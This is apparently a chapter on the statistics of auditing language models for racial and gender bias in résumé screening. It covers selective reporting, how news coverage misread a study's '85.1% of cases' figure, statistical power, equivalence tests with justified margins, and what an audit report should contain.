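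In a later paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), the same three economists graded 97 of the companies. They avoided a full ranking from best to worst because it would contain many mistakes. Their rule penalized a pair in the wrong order four times as much as it rewarded a pair in the right order. Under that rule, one company should rank below another only if the probability that it discriminates more is above 80%, and otherwise the two should tie.

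The economists sorted the companies into four grades. The five companies with the worst grade contacted White applicants 22% more often than Black applicants, while the eleven with the best grade showed very little bias. The economists expect 5.2% of all pairs of companies to be in the wrong order, but that figure is low largely because many pairs share a grade. Their reported rank correlation of 0.32 implies that about 37% of pairs are in the right order and 58% are tied, so roughly one in eight of the pairs with different grades is in the wrong order.

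The 80% rule would also suit an employer comparing models. Suppose the true gaps of models like A and B vary with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.04, and the errors in their measured gaps are independent, with standard error s. Pooling multiplies the z of 1.06 by 1/√(1 + s²/τ²), which is 0.71 here, and gives a 77% probability that A is more biased than B. Because this is below 80%, the two models would get the same grade, and the employer could choose between them on price.

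## Reporting the results, and reading a null

An auditor who has run 36 contrasts can't fit them all into an abstract. She will usually lead with the largest, move most of the others to an appendix and drop a few that seem dull. This *selective reporting* misleads readers even when every gap is real and every number is reported correctly, because the estimate she leads with is nearly always too large.

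### Why the result in the abstract is too large

Suppose a model rates applicants with White names 0.05 points higher than the same applicants with Black names, and the auditor measures this gap with a standard error of 0.05. Her estimate is significant only if it lies at least 1.96 × 0.05 = 0.098 points from zero. Any significant estimate is therefore at least about twice the true gap, and the average one is two and a half times as large. The exaggeration depends on how precisely she measures:

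| Standard error | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration | Share in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8% | 0.24 | 4.8 × | 9% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 0.125 | 2.5 × | 1% |
| 0.025 | 52% | 0.07 | 1.4 × | under 0.1% |
| 0.018 | 80% | 0.056 | 1.1 × | under 0.1% |

The table suggests that a significant result should be less impressive when it comes from a small study, though people sometimes find it more impressive because the effect showed up in so little data.

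Correcting for multiple tests makes the exaggeration worse. With 36 contrasts, Bonferroni requires an estimate of at least 3.2 standard errors, or 0.16 points here, so any estimate that passes is at least three times the true gap of 0.05. Picking the largest estimate has much the same effect, even without a significance test. If all 36 contrasts have a true gap of 0.05 and independent errors, the largest estimate will average about 0.16.

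A paper that reports every result can still give a false impression if its text dwells on the ones that stand out. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares résumés with names to a control résumé without one. It reports that a version of ChatGPT rated only Black names higher than the control for an underqualified résumé, and that a version of DeepSeek rated only women's names higher for an HR résumé. Each finding covers one model and one résumé, so readers need the results for the other combinations of model and résumé to interpret it.

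### What "85.1% of cases" means

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) reported that language models significantly favoured White-associated names "in 85.1% of cases". Many news stories repeated the figure, and most readers probably thought a "case" meant a résumé or an applicant.

The study used three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers instead of writing an answer. Comparing the lists for a résumé and a job description gives a score for how similar they are. Wilson and Caliskan collected 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations and put each of 80 names at the top of every résumé. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés in the same occupation that were most similar to it. They ran a chi-square test for each model and occupation to check whether Black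 and White names were equally common among the selected résumés.

Three models and nine occupations make 27 tests, and a case is one of those tests. White names were significantly more common in 23 of them. (That is 85.2%, so the paper's figure is slightly off. Its other two figures, 8.6% of tests favouring Black names and 6.3% showing no significant difference, don't match any whole number of tests out of 27.)

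Wilson and Caliskan tested at the 5% level and describe no correction for multiple comparisons. They found significant results in 23 of 27 tests. If the models ignored names, chance would produce one or two on average. Chance would be very unlikely to produce 23 if the tests were independent, but they aren't, because they all use the same 80 names and all three models derive from Mistral-7B.

A more basic problem is that the share of significant tests says little about the size of the bias, because it also depends on how much data went into each test. These figures treat every selection as independent:

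| White names among those selected | Selections per test | Tests that significantly favour White names |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 160 | 4% |
| 51% | 10,000 | 52% |
| 51% | 100,000 | nearly 100% |
| 60% | 160 | 72% |

A model with a slight preference can look worse than one with a strong preference because the auditor tested it on more data. If each of Wilson and Caliskan's tests combines all the job descriptions in an occupation, as their account suggests, the test for accountants covers about 105,000 selections, and a split of 50.3% to 49.7% would be significant. Those selections come from only 133 résumés and 80 names, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence. The paper plots the gaps in selection rates but doesn't state their sizes in the text.

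The result also depends on which names Wilson and Caliskan chose. In the main tests, the White names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, to match the ratio of White to Black people in the United States. When they switched to White names that were no more common than the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names favoured in 14 of the 27 tests and White names in six. The first set may better resemble a real pool of applicants, while the second better separates race from familiarity. The abstract gives the 85.1% but mentions only that name frequency has an impact, although the introduction explains that it can change which group the models favour.

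In the paper's most striking finding, White men's names beat Black men's names in all 27 tests. The 20 names for Black men include Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, which may signal religion as well as race.

### How tests turned into candidates

The University of Washington (2024) announced that the system preferred White-associated names "85% of the time", a phrase that leaves out what the researchers counted. GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates* applied the same phrase to résumés. ZME Science applied it to "three million resume-job comparisons", roughly the number of times each model compared a named résumé with a job description. People of Color in Tech's *AI Resume Screening Tools Biased Against Black Male Names, Study Finds* (2024) went further, saying that résumés with White men's names "were selected 85% of the time".

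That last claim is impossible. The researchers selected only 10% of the résumés, and half of all the résumés had White names, so they could have selected at most 20% of the résumés with White names. Even if 85% of the selected résumés had White names, the selection rates would have been only 17% for White names and 3% for Black names. With a split of 51 to 49, the rates would be 10.2% and 9.8%. A reader who knows only that 23 of 27 tests were significant can't tell which of these two splits is closer to the actual one.

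The Science News Explores article *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* reported that the models preferred male-sounding names nearly 90% of the time. In the paper it covered, the models favored men's names in 51.9% of the tests and women's names in 11.1%, and the rest showed no significant difference.

Wilson and Caliskan's own summary, in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), has the same problem. They wrote that résumés with Black men's names "were selected only 14.8% of the time" compared with those of Black women. The 14.8% is a share of tests, four out of 27. A more accurate sentence would give the number of tests and the typical gap in selection rates.

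### Three other audits

Three other well-known audits report their contrasts in quite different ways:

| Audit | Comparisons | Correction | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haim and colleagues | 84 for GPT-4: race and gender in 42 prompts | None described in the main text | From nothing to a twofold gap | Against Black names in purchases, mixed for salaries |
| An and colleagues | Six main contrasts, and 18 at hiring cut-offs | None described with the results | 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 100 for the groups compared with White men | For women, against Black men |
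| *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* | 32: four for each of eight models | None described in the main text | "Moderate", with the sizes only in a figure | For women and racial minorities |

Haim and colleagues wrote three versions of each question they put to GPT-4. The first gives no details, the second adds a description, and the third also adds a number, such as an item's market value or a candidate's previous salary. Their summary chart shows only one variation of each scenario, the one with the largest average gap. They disclose this and publish the full results in an appendix, where the gaps vary a great deal:

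| Question | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Offer for a bicycle, no details | $74 | $154 |
| Offer for a bicycle, with make and year | $338 | $342 |
| Offer for a bicycle, with market value | $394 | $394 |
| Salary for a software developer, no details | $75,828 | $74,488 |
| Salary for a lawyer, with years of experience | $67,228 | $69,338 |
| Chance of winning a city council seat, with funds raised | 45% | 52% |

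The paper concludes that the advice systematically disadvantages names associated with racial minorities and women. For race, the purchase results support this. White sellers got clearly higher offers (meaning that the 95% intervals don't overlap) in five of the nine purchase prompts, and Black sellers in none. But Black candidates got the higher average offer in seven of the nine salary prompts. The gap was clear in six of the nine, with four favouring Black candidates and two favouring White candidates. The abstract does not indicate that the salary results differ from the purchase results in this way.

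These intervals are too narrow for a claim about race in any case, because they treat each answer as a separate observation although the audit has only 20 first names per race. Haim and colleagues plotted the average result for each name, and results were fairly consistently worse for Black names when they left out the sports questions. But all the Black names had the surname Washington and all the White names had Becker, so anything peculiar to those surnames affects the whole comparison.

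An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. (The version that appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 covers five models.) They report the result for several groupings of the same applicants:

| Contrast | Gap in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All women and Black men, against White men | +0.099 | below 0.05 |
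| Women against men | +0.452 | below 0.001 |
| Black against White | −0.074 | below 0.1 |
| Black women against White men | +0.379 | below 0.001 |
| White women against White men | +0.223 | below 0.001 |
| Black men against White men | −0.303 | below 0.001 |

An auditor who reported only one row of this table could say that GPT-3.5 favours minorities, shows no significant racial bias, or penalises Black men, depending on the row. Because An and colleagues published all six rows, readers can see that the model's preference for Black women hides its penalty for Black men in the overall racial gap. The four gaps with p-values below 0.001 would survive a Bonferroni correction for six tests.

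GPT-3.5 scored applicants out of 100, mostly in multiples of five, so a gap of 0.303 points would result if about 6% of Black men dropped by one step. To estimate how the gaps would affect hiring, An and colleagues tried six cut-offs. In the text, they give figures for a cut-off of 80, which 35% of applicants reached. Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely than White men to reach it, while Black women were 1.7 points more likely and White women 1.4 points more likely. These differences are much more useful to report than a count of significant tests.

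An and colleagues also repeated the analysis on 500 random subsamples, each with a fifth of the résumés, and found similar gaps, so a handful of résumés didn't produce the result. The result still might not hold for other names, because the subsamples all draw on the same list of names.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel, Huq and Tambe used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and other signs of identity in the résumé and interview transcript. They measured the rating gaps between groups in standard deviations and clustered the standard errors by applicant. Most of the eight models rated women above men and minority candidates above White ones. A chart shows every gap with its interval, but readers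 have to read the sizes off the chart to cite them.

These audits tested different tasks, names and models, so they contradict each other less than their titles and abstracts suggest. But even audits of the same model can disagree. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version of GPT-3.5, one that found extensive racial and gender bias and one, by Veldanda and colleagues, that found neither. Haim and colleagues suggest that the Veldanda audit may have missed a difference because it recorded only yes-or-no answers.

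### Why finding nothing doesn't show fairness

In the pain-management audit and in Vohra and Ravikiran's, no contrast remained significant after correction for the full set of tests. A non-significant result shows only that the data are compatible with no difference. They may be equally compatible with a harmful difference, so the result does not establish that a model is unbiased.

Wilson and Caliskan treated nonsignificant differences as equal rates when they wrote that men's and women's names "were selected at equal rates in only 37% of cases". The rates in those ten tests may still have differed.

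To interpret a null result, a reader needs to know how large a difference the audit could have found. The *minimum detectable difference* is

(z for the significance level + z for the chance of detection) × standard error.

For one test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detection, the minimum detectable difference is (1.96 + 0.84) × SE. The customer-service audit, with its 40 pairs of names, had a standard error of 1.74 percentage points, so its minimum is 4.9 points.

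If this contrast belongs to a family of 36 with a Bonferroni correction, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 3.20 and the minimum detectable difference rises to 7.0 points. A model that deprives six in every 100 Black applicants of an interview would then pass this audit about 40% of the time.

Small audits with many outcomes have the least power. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT write letters for applicants to orthopaedic surgery training, using 30 pairs of prompts that differed only in the applicant's gender. They compared the letters on length and 32 measures of word use. With 30 pairs, the smallest difference a single test can reliably detect is 0.53 standard deviations. A Bonferroni correction for 33 tests raises this to 0.80, which most researchers would call a large effect. A null result from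 this design would therefore be compatible with substantial bias.

Some researchers calculate an audit's power from the gap they observed. This adds no information, because a non-significant gap always produces a low power estimate. The auditor should instead calculate power from the smallest gap that would matter.

### Testing whether the gap is small enough

To show that a model treats two groups nearly alike, the auditor needs an *equivalence test*. She states a margin, Δ, and her null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least Δ, rather than zero as in the usual test. Drug regulators use the same method to check that a generic drug behaves like the original.

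The standard version consists of *two one-sided tests*. If d is the estimated gap, she calculates

z₁ = (d + Δ) / SE and z₂ = (d − Δ) / SE.

If z₁ is above 1.645, she can rule out a gap of −Δ or lower. If z₂ is below −1.645, she can rule out a gap of +Δ or higher. She needs both results to conclude that the gap is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error rate on its own side.

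Suppose the customer-service audit finds that applicants with Black names get interviews 1.0 percentage point less often, and the auditor has set a margin of 3 points. With 40 pairs of names,

z₁ = (−1.0 + 3) / 1.74 = 1.15 (p = 0.13)

z₂ = (−1.0 − 3) / 1.74 = −2.30 (p = 0.01).

The first test fails. She can rule out an advantage of 3 points for Black applicants, but not a disadvantage of 3 points. The ordinary test isn't significant either (p = 0.57), so the audit has shown neither bias nor fairness. With more pairs of names, the same estimate would support a firmer conclusion:

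| Pairs of names | Estimated gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −1.0 | −4.4 to 2.4 | −3.9 to 1.9 | Undecided |
| 160 | −1.0 | −2.7 to 0.7 | −2.4 to 0.4 | Smaller than the margin |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | −1.7 to −0.3 | −1.6 to −0.4 | Real, but smaller than the margin |
| 160 | −5.0 | −6.7 to −3.3 | −6.4 to −3.6 | Real, and larger than the margin |

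The third row shows that a gap can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. This will happen often in very large audits, and the accurate conclusion is that the model has a small bias of known size.

An auditor who hopes to show that a model has little or no bias should choose her sample size with this test in mind. For an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 3 points, she needs about 115 pairs if the true gap is zero and about 185 if it is 1 point.

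### Justifying the margin

The choice of margin can decide the result, so the auditor has to justify it by the harm it allows. If 5,000 people with Black names apply to the employer each year, an auditor who sets a margin of 3 percentage points accepts that up to 150 of them may lose an interview because of their names. The margin is too wide if the employer isn't willing to say so publicly.

The four-fifths rule makes a poor margin. If the model interviews 60% of White applicants, the rule allows a rate of 48% for Black applicants, which would mean 600 lost interviews a year. Another possible margin is the gap found among human employers, such as the 2.1 points in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, but passing that test would show only that the model is no worse than employers who discriminate.

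Auditors can also take the margin from earlier audits, as Vohra and Ravikiran did when they used the largest effects Lukk had published. This is a reasonable way to test whether an earlier finding holds elsewhere. But the largest published effect is likely to be exaggerated, and too wide a margin makes it too easy to declare a model fair.

The auditor has to fix the margin before she sees the data. With 40 pairs, the 90% interval reached −3.9 points, so she could pass the test by announcing a margin of 4 points afterwards. To guard against the suspicion that she did this, she can also report the narrowest margin the data would support, which is 3.9 points here. A reader who thinks only 2 points are tolerable can then see that the audit doesn't rule out a larger difference.

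### What a null leaves open

Even a convincing null applies only to the prompts in the audit. When Haim and colleagues told GPT-4 that a software developer had previously earned $105,000, it suggested almost exactly $110,000 whatever the candidate's name, and the average offers to Black and White candidates differed by $20. The difference was $30 when the prompt gave only the developer's years of experience, and $1,340 when it gave no details. In the sports questions that included a typical ranking, GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. An auditor who used only prompts that supply a number like this would get a very precise null, because the model would be repeating that number or adjusting it slightly.

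A null result is also weak evidence about how a model treats a group if the model can't identify that group from a name. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to identify the race and gender of the invented applicants, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

A model could pass a name-substitution audit by deleting names before it reads the résumés, yet still disadvantage a group through other details, such as a college or previous employer. The audit would correctly show that names make no difference, but not whether the company's hiring is fair.

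### What a report must contain

| Item | Error it would expose |
|---|---|
| The number of comparisons, including pilots and dropped cells | A striking result picked from many |
| Every estimate with its standard error | An exaggerated gap in the abstract |
| The size of the gap in interviews, points or dollars, beside any share of significant tests | A tiny gap that looks like pervasive bias |
| The definition of a case, and the number of names and résumés behind each test | Repeated answers that pass for separate evidence |
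| The full list of names, with a result for each | A gap that comes from one odd name or from how common the names are |
| The family of tests, the correction and all uncorrected p-values | A family chosen to rescue or bury a result |
| A dated plan and every departure from it | An analysis chosen after seeing the answers |
| The value each measure takes when names make no difference | Noise that looks like bias |
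| How often the model recognises the cue | A null from a model that never noticed the group |
| For any null, the minimum detectable difference, the narrowest margin the data support and the reason for the chosen margin | An audit too small to find a harmful gap |
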